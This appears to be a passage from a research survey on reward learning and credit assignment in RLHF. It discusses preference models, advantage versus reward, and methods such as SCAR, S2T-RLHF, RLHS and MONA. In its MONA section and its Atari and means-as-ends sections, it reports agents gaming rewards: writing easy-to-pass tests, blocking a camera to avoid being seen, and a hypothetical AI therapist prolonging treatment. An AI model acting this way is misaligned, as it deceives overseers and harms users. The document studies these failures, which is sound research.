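Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, gained less from Shapley values. They also trained a seven-billion-parameter model to follow instructions. Dividing the reward among tokens using Shapley values alone led to a score of 5.91, compared with 5.94 for the undivided reward. The score rose to 6.58 when they added shares from another method for explaining predictions and searched for the best weighting over 25 trials. Adding attention weights as a third source lowered it to 5.74. They convert the shares into positive fractions before distributing the reward, so a harmful phrase can't get a negative share in an otherwise good response. This may explain part of the difference from SCAR, but the two studies also trained their models differently.

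Chen and colleagues argue that dividing the score too finely amplifies noise. People judge sentences and claims, while the influence of a single token on the reward model's score may be accidental. Their method, S2T-RLHF, divides the score in stages:

1. It deletes single words from each sentence, in up to three different ways, and measures how the reward model's score changes.
2. It uses these changes to estimate each sentence's influence, and gives every sentence a positive share by a bargaining rule meant to keep one sentence from taking nearly everything.
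3. A small network divides each sentence's share among its tokens.
4. The share becomes a factor, kept within limits, that multiplies the advantage of the whole response.

The last stage of S2T-RLHF multiplies the response's advantage by a factor for each token, and keeps that factor within set limits. Suppose the response has an advantage of 2 and the settings allow factors between 0.5 and 1.5. The most important tokens then get an advantage of 3 and the least important get 1. A poor sentence in a good response therefore still becomes more likely, though by a smaller amount, whereas SCAR can make it less likely.

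With GPT-4o-mini as the judge and a two-billion-parameter Gemma model as the policy, S2T-RLHF won 58.1% of comparisons against ordinary PPO and lost 28.4%. With a four-billion-parameter Qwen model, it won 56.8% and lost 29.8%. Its lead over SCAR was smaller, at 45.6% to 35.3% with Gemma and 46.3% to 35.6% with Qwen. When a reward model scored a larger Gemma model's responses on five datasets, S2T-RLHF was clearly ahead of SCAR on two, almost level on two and behind on one. A training step took 21 seconds with S2T-RLHF, 27 with SCAR and 12 with PPO.

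The evidence that coarser division is more stable is weaker. In one run with a high learning rate, SCAR's training reward fell below zero for long periods, while S2T-RLHF's did not. Over the first 1,000 steps at the normal learning rate, the training objective fluctuated about a tenth as much with S2T-RLHF as with PPO. But the reported spreads are far larger than these averages, and each average comes from only three runs.

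None of the three studies compares its method with REINFORCE or RLOO. If those simpler algorithms do better than PPO, some of the gains may disappear when measured against them.

### Moving a score and changing it

SCAR doesn't change the reward model's estimate of people's preferences. It divides each response's score into shares that add up to the original, so without discounting, every response keeps the same return and the same ranking. Cao and colleagues prove that the best policies are therefore also the same. SCAR's higher scores must come from easier optimisation, since PPO with the undivided reward had not reached the best policy by the end of training. S2T-RLHF also leaves the reward model unchanged, but it rescales advantages within limits, so this proof does not directly apply to it.

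Even a bad division leaves the preferences between responses intact, and mainly makes the policy learn more slowly. This is reassuring because the reward model has to score text unlike anything it trained on. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Zhang, 2025) criticises earlier methods for scoring unfinished responses, which gives inaccurate rewards for this reason. The objection partly applies to SCAR too, since a response with blanks in it is also unfamiliar text.

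For the same reason, dividing a score can't correct errors in it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that if the reward model overrates an undesirable response, their method will pass the error on to the response's sentences and tokens.

When people label individual steps, they add information, which redistributing a score does not. Suppose a reward model scores one response 3 and another 2.5. Shapley values may divide the 3 into −1 and 4, but the first response still ranks higher. If a person then marks one of its sentences as false, a reward model trained on that label may lower the total to 1, which reverses the ranking. Step-level labels can thus correct an error of inference that redistribution leaves in place. Cao and colleagues cite two 2023 studies, by Wu and colleagues and by Lightman and colleagues, in which such labels led to better performance than judgements of whole responses.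 Step-level labels are expensive, and Koo and colleagues add that annotators often disagree about them.

### When the agent acts over many turns

A response is no longer a single action when the outside world reacts to it. An agent that repairs software may read files, run tests and edit code over 50 turns before anyone judges the result. At 500 tokens per turn, one score covers 25,000 tokens. Counting each turn as one action reduces this to 50 decisions, but if all are equally important, detecting the effect of one still takes about 200 episodes by the earlier calculation.

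The methods for dividing a score are also harder to apply here. SCAR estimates a sentence's contribution by blanking it and scoring what remains. If someone blanks the turn in which an agent opened a file, the transcript still contains everything the agent did with that file's contents. A fair comparison would require rerunning the episode from that point. Chen and colleagues expect sentences to be a poor unit for executable code and mathematical proofs, where one step depends closely on another. They suggest feedback on the process or feedback from a program that checks the result. Neither they nor Cao and colleagues tested agents that act over many turns.

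Long episodes also make the reward model's task harder, because a person comparing two 50-turn transcripts gives only one answer. Judging each turn separately would shorten the delay between a turn and its feedback for both the reward model and the policy, provided people can tell what a turn contributed before they see how the episode ends.

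## When people judge a step, do they report its reward or its expected consequences?

People who judge a turn before the episode ends can only guess what it will lead to, and the guess affects their answer. A chess player who sees White give up a rook for a winning attack will approve of the move, although White has not won anything yet. By working out which move matters, the player has done the credit assignment that a reinforcement learning algorithm would otherwise have to do. If a reward model treats the player's approval as a reward, the agent earns reward for reaching promising positions whether or not it goes on to win.

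### Three models of a choice

Christiano and colleagues' preference model assumes that people judge a clip by the sum of the rewards inside it, its partial return, and ignore what happens afterwards. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) give an example where this seems wrong. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape. Only the second clip includes a penalty, for the scrape, so the first has the higher partial return, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

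Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its *regret*, the amount by which its actions fall short of the best ones:

$$\text{regret} = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big] = -\sum_t A^*(s_t,a_t)$$

V\* and Q\* are the expected returns under the best policy, and A\* is the optimal advantage. Regret is zero if every action in the clip was as good as possible, and positive otherwise. (Li and Yan used the same word for the total shortfall over a whole training run.)

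Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose a third score, the *bootstrapped return*. It adds the person's estimate of what comes after the clip to the partial return:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_T)$$

Here V is the person's belief about the value of the last state, which may be wrong. All three models put their score into the Bradley-Terry formula, with regret negated.

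Suppose a van has to reach an address and gets a reward of -1 for every square it drives. Rewards are not discounted. In clip A, the van starts ten squares away and drives one square closer. In clip B, it starts three squares away and drives one square in the wrong direction.

| Score | Clip A | Clip B | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | −1 | Either, 50% each |
| Regret | 0 | 2 | A, 88% |
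| Bootstrapped return | −10 | −5 | B, over 99% |

Regret measures how well the van drove, while bootstrapped return also depends on how close it ended up to its goal. The two predict the same choices if both clips start in the same state, nothing happens by chance and the person's beliefs are correct. They differ when luck matters. Buying a lottery ticket is a poor decision as measured by regret, even if the ticket wins, but the other two scores include the prize.

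### Praise for single actions

The same question came up earlier in work on systems that learn from praise and criticism. In TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, a trainer watches the agent and signals approval or disapproval as it acts. The agent learns to predict this signal and takes the action it predicts will get the most approval. It doesn't add up the approval it expects later, because Knox and Stone assumed the trainer had already considered the action's consequences.

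COACH, which MacGlashan and colleagues introduced in 2017, treats a person's feedback as the action's advantage over the agent's current policy. Praise for an action should then fade as the agent improves. In the column of five squares, stepping down from the centre has a positive advantage for an agent that chooses its direction by tossing a coin, but zero advantage for one that always moves down. If a system treated this feedback as a reward, the reward for the move would disappear as the agent learned to make it. COACH instead uses the feedback in place of the advantage when it updates the policy, so feedback of zero leaves the policy unchanged.

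### How people judged a delivery van

The best evidence for regret comes from a driving game in a 2022 study by Knox and colleagues. A van on a grid of 100 squares earns 50 for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ends the episode. Each square driven costs a little, and coins and roadblocks change that cost slightly. The researchers explained these rewards as amounts of money, let participants drive the van, and then asked each participant to compare 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants.

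Regret predicted these preferences better than partial return. Its average cross-entropy loss was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. Regret therefore gave people's actual choices a typical probability of about 57%, and partial return about 54%. The difference is small, but it is consistent with the finding that, among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects improved more.

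The choice of model mattered most when there were few preferences. With roughly 18 to 90 preferences, rewards learned under the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than those learned under the partial return model. With about 180 or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving. The comparison somewhat favours partial return, because Knox and colleagues collected part of the data specifically to help that model. Without that data, partial return led to worse driving than random moves.

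However, the participants knew the true reward and had practised the task. Regret is defined relative to the best way to continue, which someone judging a legal argument or a robot's unfamiliar strategy may not know. The game also had no chance events, so the results can't show whether people judge the quality of decisions or the outcomes they expect.

If people judge by regret, their choices contain information that partial return leaves out. For example, adding a constant to every step's reward can make it best for the van never to arrive. People with that reward would prefer clips in which the van keeps avoiding its destination, so their actual choices rule that reward out. Knox and colleagues prove that, under this model, unlimited choices between all possible clips of a given length determine which policies are best, even if people never err.

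Using this information takes a lot of computation. Calculating the regret of a clip requires the best policy for the reward currently being considered. This reward changes throughout training, so inferring it involves solving an optimisation problem repeatedly. Knox and colleagues avoided this by preparing a set of policies in advance and estimating the best values from those. If none of the prepared policies is good for a candidate reward, the estimate of regret will be poor.

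### Mistaking advantage for reward

Most RLHF systems assume that people choose by partial return, whether or not they do. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) work out what such a system learns from people who judge by regret. The system assigns each step a number so that the sums over clips predict people's choices. Under the regret model, optimal advantages predict choices this way. With enough data, the supposed reward model therefore learns the optimal advantage, apart from a possible constant.

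If the advantage is exact, using it as a reward does no harm. The highest possible advantage is zero, and only the best actions reach it, so the agent gets the highest return by taking the best action every time. The discount factor makes no difference, because the agent never has to accept a loss now for a gain later.

This is a case of potential shaping, which, as Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999, never changes the best policies. If each state's potential is its optimal value, shaping adds the discounted value of the next state and subtracts the value of the current one, which turns the reward into the optimal advantage. In the column of five squares, with a discount factor of 0.9, the shaped rewards are:

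| Move | True reward | Added by shaping | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the centre, down | 0 | 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0 | 0 |
| From the centre, up | 0 | 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171 | −0.171 |
| From just above the goal, down | 1 | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 |
| From just above the goal, up | 0 | 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.19 | −0.19 |

With the true reward, an agent in the centre has to discover that the benefit of moving down comes one step later. With the shaped reward, it can compare 0 with −0.171 immediately, so the person has in effect solved the credit assignment problem for it. In 100 random grids, Knox and colleagues found that agents learned faster from the estimated advantage than from the true reward, though the estimates were unusually good because a program supplied 100,000 error-free preferences for each grid. In Christiano and colleagues' robot tasks, by contrast, any shaping came from the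 reward model.

Potential shaping is safe because it penalises the agent for leaving a good state. Without discounting, the potentials cancel whenever the agent returns to where it started, so shaping adds no reward for a round trip. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles.

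A learned estimate of the advantage can cause the same problem. Driving one square closer to the address has an advantage of 0 for the van, and driving one square away has an advantage of −2, so a round trip between two squares totals −2. But comparisons of equally long clips can't determine a constant added to every step. If the estimate is 1.1 too high for every move, a round trip totals 0.2, and without discounting the van gets the highest total by never arriving.

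The same error would be harmless if the van took the action with the highest estimated advantage in each square, since a constant doesn't change the ranking of actions. Knox and colleagues compared the two ways of using the estimate in 1,080 runs on small grids. Performance differed in only 75 runs, and in 73 of them the total for the most rewarding loop correctly predicted which approach did better. When that total was positive, the agent that treated the estimate as a reward never ended the episode. When it was negative, that agent always tried to end the episode, even if the true reward favoured carrying on.

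Knox and colleagues suggest a partial remedy. When an episode ends early, they extend the clip with steps in which nothing happens and the reward is zero. Comparisons that include these steps help determine the constant. Agents that used the estimated advantage as a reward performed poorly without these steps. Adding them brought the estimated advantage of the best action closer to its correct value of zero. But they warn that the learned reward often still gives the agent an arbitrary reason to seek or avoid the end of the episode.

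The same analysis offers a new justification for training a chatbot to maximise the score of each response separately, as developers usually do, even if the conversation continues. This is hard to justify if the score is a reward, because a response can affect later turns. But if raters already consider where the conversation will go, the score is an estimated advantage, and choosing the response with the highest score is correct. Adding up such scores over many turns could give the chatbot a reason to prolong the conversation.

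### Treating means as ends

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a case where foresight in the learned reward is disastrous. The reward model scores only states and ignores actions. People compare two single steps from the same state and choose by bootstrapped return. The starting state contributes equally to both scores, so the choice depends only on the values of the two states where the steps end. To predict the choices, the reward model must give those two states rewards that differ by exactly as much as their values do. With unlimited comparisons that connect all the states, each state's learned reward is therefore its value plus the same constant.

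Marklund and colleagues illustrate the consequences with three states. The agent can try to move on or stay where it is:

- In the **common state**, the reward is 0. An attempt to move on succeeds with probability ε, and otherwise the agent remains there.
- At the **means**, the reward is −1. The agent can stay there or move on to the end with certainty.
- At the **end**, the reward is M. The agent then always returns to the common state.

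The person wants the highest average reward per step. Let ε be 0.1 and M be 25. An agent that always moves on spends an average of ten steps in the common state, then one at the means and one at the end. It earns 24 every twelve steps, an average of 2 per step, which is the highest possible.

When a task never ends, the value of a state measures how much more than this average the agent can expect to earn from there. If the common state has a value of 0, the end has a value of 25 − 2 + 0 = 23, and the means has a value of −1 − 2 + 23 = 20. The reward model has learned these values and treats them as rewards:

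| Behaviour | True average reward | Average learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always move on | 2 | 3.6 |
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Stay at the means | −1 | 20 |

The agent therefore stays at the means forever. Moving on would earn it 23 at the end, but only once, and it would then spend about ten steps in the common state with no reward. Staying gives it a true average of −1, the worst possible in this world. With ε at 0.1, the agent still stays forever whenever M is above about 1.12.

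Longer clips reduce the problem but don't remove it, because the learned reward then mixes true rewards with values. In the example, if the learned reward is a weighted average of the two, the agent stays at the means once the weight on value is above about 15%. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed weight on value, however small, has the same effect if M is large enough and ε is small enough. For a weight of 5%, their proof requires M to be above 3,600 and ε below 1/60.

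They expect similar failures when an agent can rarely reach its goal but can easily stay at a step toward it that has no value in itself. One of their hypothetical examples is an AI therapist for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. These patients practise resisting a compulsion, such as hand-washing, first for a minute and then for longer. A reward model trained on transcripts might give a high reward for each short success. Since a cured patient stops coming, the therapist would get more reward by repeating the easy exercise than by completing the treatment.

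The closest thing to evidence from a complex environment is the Atari study by Ibarz and colleagues, in which the agent sometimes got stuck in reward pits. Marklund and colleagues interpret its behaviour at the top of a ladder in *Montezuma's Revenge* as treating means as ends. They think the reward model in *Private Eye* may have made a different mistake, rewarding the agent for nearly catching a suspect. They also cite a 2015 study by Ho and colleagues, which found that people often praise an action for its quality rather than its immediate result. Treating this praise as a reward could also keep an agent in unrewarding states.

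### Why one learned reward works and the other fails

Both learned functions reflect the person's foresight, but only the exact advantage preserves the best policies when used as a reward. Unlike the value, it depends on the action as well as the state. In the three-state example, moving on has an advantage of 0 in every state, staying in the common state has −2, and staying at the means has −3. An agent rewarded with these numbers correctly moves on every time.

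The advantage works because it subtracts the value of the state the agent leaves. An agent that stays at the means arrives in a state with value 20 but also leaves one with value 20, so the two cancel. Its reward of −1 is 3 below the average reward of 2, which gives the advantage of −3. A reward that depends only on the state where the agent arrives can't include this subtraction, because it is the same wherever the agent came from. It amounts to potential shaping without the term for the state the agent leaves.

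But a reward that depends on actions can fail too. If people only compare steps from the same state, the reward model can add the same number to the reward of every action in that state without changing its predictions. Suppose it adds 5 to both actions at the means. Staying there now earns 2 per step, while always moving on earns 5 every twelve steps, or about 0.42 per step. So the agent stays at the means again, even though the reward correctly ranks the actions in every state. Comparing clips with different starting states could reveal the error if people judge by regret.

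In the harmful cases, a loop gets too much reward compared with the alternatives. The van can keep driving back and forth or arrive, after which it gets no more reward, so any loop with a positive total is enough to keep it driving. In the three-state example, the task never ends and the alternative to staying at the means is a longer loop through the end, so the loops' average rewards matter. The exact advantage gives every loop its true reward minus 2 per step, which leaves their order unchanged. A poor estimate may also rank the actions within a state wrongly, in which case even an agent that just picks the highest-scoring action will choose badly.

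The agent's planning horizon also matters. Suppose the agent in the three-state example receives the values as rewards but looks only one step ahead. At the means, it compares 20 for staying with 23 for moving on, so it moves on. In the common state, it compares 0 for staying with an average of 2 for trying to move, so it tries. Both choices are correct, although the same reward model leads an agent with a long horizon to fail. The person has already added up the future consequences, and the long-horizon agent adds them up again. TAMER avoids this double counting by maximising only the predicted approval of the next action.

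### Learning the goal and the forecast separately

A system can also try to separate what people want from what they expect. Marklund and Van Roy fit two functions to people's choices, one for the reward and one for the value of the last state, and train the agent only on the reward. Unlike a method based on regret, this can work even if people have false beliefs about the environment.

The experiment simulated two people who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a 25-square grid. One believed the robot could pass through a wall and reappear on the opposite side, so this person overrated the other corners and the two made different choices. The system still recovered the same reward from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a lot for such a small grid. It learned much more slowly when people's forecasts influenced their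 choices more strongly.

Choosing clips that end in the same state helps because the forecast of what follows is then the same for both and cancels out. If the reward may depend on actions and there are no chance events, comparisons of single steps can't determine whether people like an action itself or the state it leads to, but comparisons of longer clips can.

Marklund and Van Roy also consider what happens if the designer assumes the wrong model. The table shows whether unlimited choices lead to a reward that matches people's preferences, provided the agent knows how the environment works:

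| How people choose | Designer assumes partial return | Designer assumes regret | Designer assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Regret, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regret, with false beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

Bootstrapped return is the safest assumption. It includes partial return as the special case where the forecast is always zero. But it requires the system to learn a second function from the same data. These results also come from theory and simulated choices, so they do not establish that bootstrapped return describes real people better than regret does.

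### Asking people to judge differently

Designers can also choose a preference model first and then encourage people to follow it. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried this with a similar driving game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025). In one experiment, participants comparing clips saw either each clip's partial return or its regret. About 40 people saw each score, and both groups' choices shifted clearly towards the score they were shown. This intervention is not a practical remedy, because it requires the true reward.

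In a second experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught groups of ten people to calculate either partial return or regret. Both groups followed the model they had learned. Other groups learned a model in the driving game and then judged a different game with a spaceship. Training in partial return still had an effect there, but training in regret did not. Calculating regret may have tired participants, since those who learned it reported more difficulty concentrating. Untrained participants were also already fairly close to the regret model, which left less room for improvement.

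The simplest intervention changed only the wording of the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", and the others saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" With nine people in each group, the question about immediate outcomes produced a small but statistically significant shift in choices towards partial return. The question about decision-making had no significant effect on how well regret predicted people's choices. In a version of the game with chance events, a question meant to make people judge expected outcomes instead shifted their choices significantly towards regret.

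Most of these interventions improved the learned rewards, but teaching people about partial return in the driving game made the learned rewards worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the gaps that comparisons based on partial return leave in the reward. Getting people to follow a preference model more closely doesn't help if choices made according to that model can't identify the right reward.

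The interventions also require different knowledge from raters. To follow partial return, raters need to recognise what is good or bad within the clip, but they don't need to predict what happens next. To follow regret, they need to know the best available action and its consequences. All participants learned the true reward before they judged anything, so the experiments tested whether people can turn a known reward into choices that follow partial return or regret, but not whether new instructions help people express wishes that nobody has defined for them.

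### Replacing the rater's forecast

RLHS, a method that Liang, Hu and colleagues introduced in 2025, shows raters simulated outcomes before they judge. Suppose a shopping assistant tells a customer that a television has a feature it lacks. A customer who rates the conversation immediately may be delighted. With RLHS, a language model first simulates what happens when the customer buys the television, and the customer rates the conversation after seeing the simulated outcome.

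In Liang and colleagues' experiments with shopping advice, ordinary RLHF increased customers' immediate satisfaction while the advice became less useful to them. Training with simulated outcomes made the advice more useful, and a study with human participants supported this result. They also tested the method on restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses.

RLHS reduces how much raters have to predict by showing them more of the consequences, which in terms of bootstrapped return means a longer clip. Raters still have to know whether they like the outcome, and the simulation has to be realistic enough for their judgement to apply to the real world. Liang and colleagues argue that the method can help even if the trained model supplies the simulation, because the response has less influence on what raters expect. But if the simulation leaves out a delayed harm, raters can't take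 it into account.

MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), which Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, relies on an overseer's forecast instead. At each step, the agent receives the immediate reward plus the overseer's approval, which reflects how useful the overseer expects the step to be later. Training adjusts each action using only the feedback for that step, so the agent has no incentive to prepare a trick that would raise its reward several steps later.

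In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it earned a reward if the program passed, so it learned to write tests that were easy to pass. With MONA, the reward for passing no longer influenced how it wrote the tests, and it did not learn this form of reward hacking. In a grid world, an agent trained in the ordinary way learned to block a camera so it could collect more reward without being seen, but one trained with MONA did not.

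The three-state example shows why this can work. If the overseer's approval equals the value of the next state, a one-step agent moves on from the means, while an agent that added up this approval over many steps would stay there. MONA therefore makes foresight in human feedback useful, but it requires an overseer who can recognise a good step before its results are visible. If the overseer overrates a step, the agent will take it, and later failures won't correct the mistake unless the overseer learns from them. The agent may also fail to learn good plans whose first steps the overseer doesn't understand. A Go program trained this way would avoid a winning move that its overseer considered a blunder, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning could learn the move's value from the game's result.

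## How do researchers tell a wrong reward from an agent that failed to learn?

An agent's low score doesn't show whether its reward model was wrong or whether it failed to learn from a good one. In test settings, where the true reward is known, researchers can find out. Ibarz and colleagues did this for their Atari agents and considered four possible causes:

1. The reward model does not fit the judgements it trained on.
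2. The agent does not maximise the predicted reward.
3. Raters make mistakes.
4. Raters want something other than a high game score.

The agent's failure to maximise the predicted reward is an optimisation problem, while the other three causes are inference problems. A synthetic oracle rules out mistakes and differing wishes because it answers from the game's score.

The list omits a fifth cause, which is that a reward model can fit every judgement and still be wrong about behaviour nobody has judged. This happened when agents exploited frozen reward models.

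### Does the reward model fit the judgements?

The loss on the judgements measures how well the reward model fits them, but it is hard to interpret on its own because the loss on a tie is at least log 2, about 0.69, whatever the model predicts. If 60% of the pairs are ties, the average loss can't fall below about 0.42. Ibarz and colleagues therefore compared each game's loss with the lowest value its ties allow. The loss was fairly close to this minimum in *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, 50% to 100% above it in *Q\*bert* and *Hero*, and more than four times as high in *Enduro*. Part of these gaps may come from the assumption that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which gives even a perfect reward model a loss of about 0.05 on every clear choice.

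The reward model had its worst fit on *Enduro*, yet the agent played well. The game awards points continuously, so the oracle ranks one clip above another even when they differ by a single point. The reward model didn't capture these small differences, but it learned the events that matter, such as crashes.

Ibarz and colleagues also compared the rewards themselves. They let a successfully trained agent play, added up the true and the learned reward over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps, and plotted one total against the other. If the learned reward is right, all points lie on a straight line, which may have any upward slope. The line may also start at any height, because these agents played one endless episode, in which adding a constant to every step's reward doesn't change which behavior is best.

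With synthetic labels, the predicted and true rewards agreed reasonably well in most games, especially when summed over 1,000 steps. But sums over long stretches can hide timing errors. Suppose a game gives a point for picking up a coin, while the reward model gives it when the agent comes within one step of the coin. In normal play the totals match, yet an agent that repeatedly steps towards the coin and back collects the predicted reward each time without earning a point. Ibarz and colleagues suspect that imprecise timing made some of their reward models exploitable. Their plots also cover only the behaviour of successfully trained agents, so they can't reveal errors in how the reward model scores other behaviour.

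### Human labels, synthetic labels and deliberate mistakes

If an agent does well with synthetic labels and badly with human ones, the learning algorithm is probably not the cause. Christiano and colleagues saw this in the game *Q\*bert*. Their agent never got past the first level with human labels, but with synthetic labels it eventually did almost as well as an agent trained on the true score.

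Plots from the later study suggest that people missed fine differences, such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two. The reward model trained on their labels didn't reflect these differences over 25 steps, but it agreed well with the score over 1,000 steps. Agents trained with human labels performed about as well as those trained with synthetic ones. The agents had also seen expert games, which may have made up for the coarser reward.

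In *Montezuma's Revenge*, *Pong* and *Breakout*, agents trained on human labels did clearly worse than agents trained on synthetic ones, even with expert games to learn from. To test whether mistakes were the reason, Ibarz and colleagues added errors to the synthetic labels. Their human raters had made mistakes in 5% to 10% of comparisons, and errors at that rate hardly mattered in most games. In *Pong* and *Breakout*, the raters evidently cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes did best under the learned reward by dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart.

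Labelling errors hurt performance in *Montezuma's Revenge*, probably because ties are so common there. Suppose only 2% of 6,800 pairs, or 136, have a clear winner. If a tenth of all labels are wrong, about 670 ties are labelled as having a winner, and these false winners outnumber the correctly labelled real ones by more than five to one. The raters' penalty for deaths also hurt performance, so both labelling errors and a different goal contributed to the failure.

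Random errors only roughly imitate human ones. Christiano and colleagues found that human labels in Atari often worked about as well as a set of synthetic labels 40% smaller. They suggest that this was due to mistakes, disagreement between contractors, and an uneven pace of labelling, which could concentrate labels on a narrow range of behaviour. An oracle that errs at random but answers on schedule doesn't reproduce the disagreement or the uneven pace.

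### Taking one difficulty away

Training the same agent on the true reward removes the need to infer the reward from feedback. In *Q\*bert*, Ibarz and colleagues' agent scored 21,800 with the true reward and 14,000 with a reward learned from synthetic labels, while the human expert averaged 89,210. Most of the gap between the agent and the expert therefore remained even with the true reward, as it did in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

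But an agent can score higher with a learned reward than with the true one. In *Pong*, the agent scored 19 with the learned reward and 11 with the true one. A learned reward can be easier to learn from, so good results with it don't prove that the algorithm would also succeed with the true reward.

The opposite control keeps the learned reward but replaces the learning agent with a program that calculates the best policy exactly. This is possible for any reward in a small world such as the column of five squares. If the calculated policy goes to the wrong end, exploration, forgetting and credit assignment can't be the cause. An Atari game has far too many states for this calculation.

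Developers can also test the learning algorithm separately, on small tasks with known rewards that each isolate one difficulty. Osband and colleagues published a collection of such tasks, bsuite, in 2019. In its exploration task, *Deep Sea*, the agent moves down a square grid one row at a time and finds the treasure only if it also moves right at every step. With 20 rows, random moves succeed about once in a million attempts. In a credit assignment task, the agent decides at the start whether to take an umbrella, then receives many irrelevant rewards before the weather shows whether the choice was right. In a memory task, the agent sees a cue at the start and needs it at the end.

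Memory and credit assignment are easy to confuse because both involve long delays. In 2023, Ni, Ma and colleagues separated them with two versions of a T-shaped maze, in which a cue tells the agent which way to turn at the far end. In one version, the agent sees the cue at the start and only has to remember it. In the other, it must first make a detour to see the cue, so it also has to learn that the detour leads to a reward much later. Agents with a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, could remember the cue for up to 1,500 steps, but they were no better at learning to make the detour than agents with an older type of network.

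### Choosing responses instead of training on them

For language models, researchers can test a reward model without training the policy by using *best-of-n sampling*. The language model generates n responses to a prompt, and the one the reward model scores highest becomes the answer. The language model's weights don't change, so forgetting and errors in assigning credit to tokens can't explain a bad result. If the chosen responses are bad although the language model also generated good ones, the reward model ranked them incorrectly.

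*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) compares this method with reinforcement learning. A "gold" reward model took the place of people, so the true score was known, and the proxy reward models under test learned from its judgements. For best-of-n, the gold score followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

where α and β are fitted constants and the KL divergence from the original model is log n − (n − 1)/n. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the gold score would rise until n is about 150 and then fall, as the search increasingly finds responses that the proxy overrates.

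Reinforcement learning needed a larger divergence than best-of-n both to raise the gold score and to start lowering it. But the relation between proxy score and gold score was similar for both methods. Since best-of-n doesn't train the policy, this suggests that the later decline comes mainly from errors in the reward model. In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues found a similar decline with DPO and related methods.

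Best-of-n removes only part of the exploration problem, because the reward model can't pick a response that never turns up among the samples.

### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks all responses correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, but can do worse in RLHF than a less accurate one. This is because training also depends on how much the scores differ among the responses the policy usually produces. If they hardly differ, training changes the policy very little.

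Suppose a language model has three possible responses to a prompt:

| Response | Probability at the start | True reward | Accurate reward model | Inaccurate reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 49.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Decent | 49.5% | 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Excellent | 1% | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

The accurate reward model ranks the excellent, decent and poor responses correctly, but it gives nearly the same reward to the decent and poor ones, which are the two common responses. The inaccurate model wrongly ranks the decent response first. But a small training step with the inaccurate model raises the true reward about 85 times as much as one with the accurate model, because it immediately shifts the policy from the poor response towards the decent one. With enough training, the accurate model would do better, because the policy would end up writing the excellent response.

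With best-of-16, the accurate model is better from the start. It picks the excellent response whenever it appears, which happens for 15% of prompts. The average true reward is about 0.57, compared with about 0.50 for the inaccurate model.

Training with the accurate reward model starts slowly because of an optimisation difficulty, even though replacing the reward model would fix it. The slow start also depends on the policy, since a language model that already wrote the excellent response a third of the time would learn quickly from the same scores. A developer therefore can't predict how well a reward model will train a particular policy from its accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons.

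### Good behaviour from a wrong reward

Researchers usually judge a learned reward by training an agent on it and watching what the agent does. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out that a correct reward looks bad under this test if the agent fails to learn from it, and that a wrong reward can look good. Suppose a person prefers state A to B and B to C, while the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent correctly goes to A, but if A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the worst of the three.

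*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a network that learned the reward of a small grid world from an expert's moves. The agent was supposed to cover a goal block, but the network appeared to have learned to reward a visual cue that accompanied success. If the world also contained an object that destroys the goal, an agent following the learned reward would go to that object and earn none of the actual reward.

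Sometimes the reward contributes almost nothing to good behaviour. In 2023, Li, Misra and colleagues found that offline reinforcement learning agents, which learn from a fixed set of recorded behaviour, performed well on many standard datasets even when every reward was zero or had the wrong sign. Offline algorithms are designed to be pessimistic about actions missing from the data, so the agents learned to stay close to the recorded behaviour. In many datasets, the recordings also last longer when the behaviour is good, for example because an episode ends when a robot falls. A robot that stays close to such data will tend to avoid falling, whatever the rewards are.

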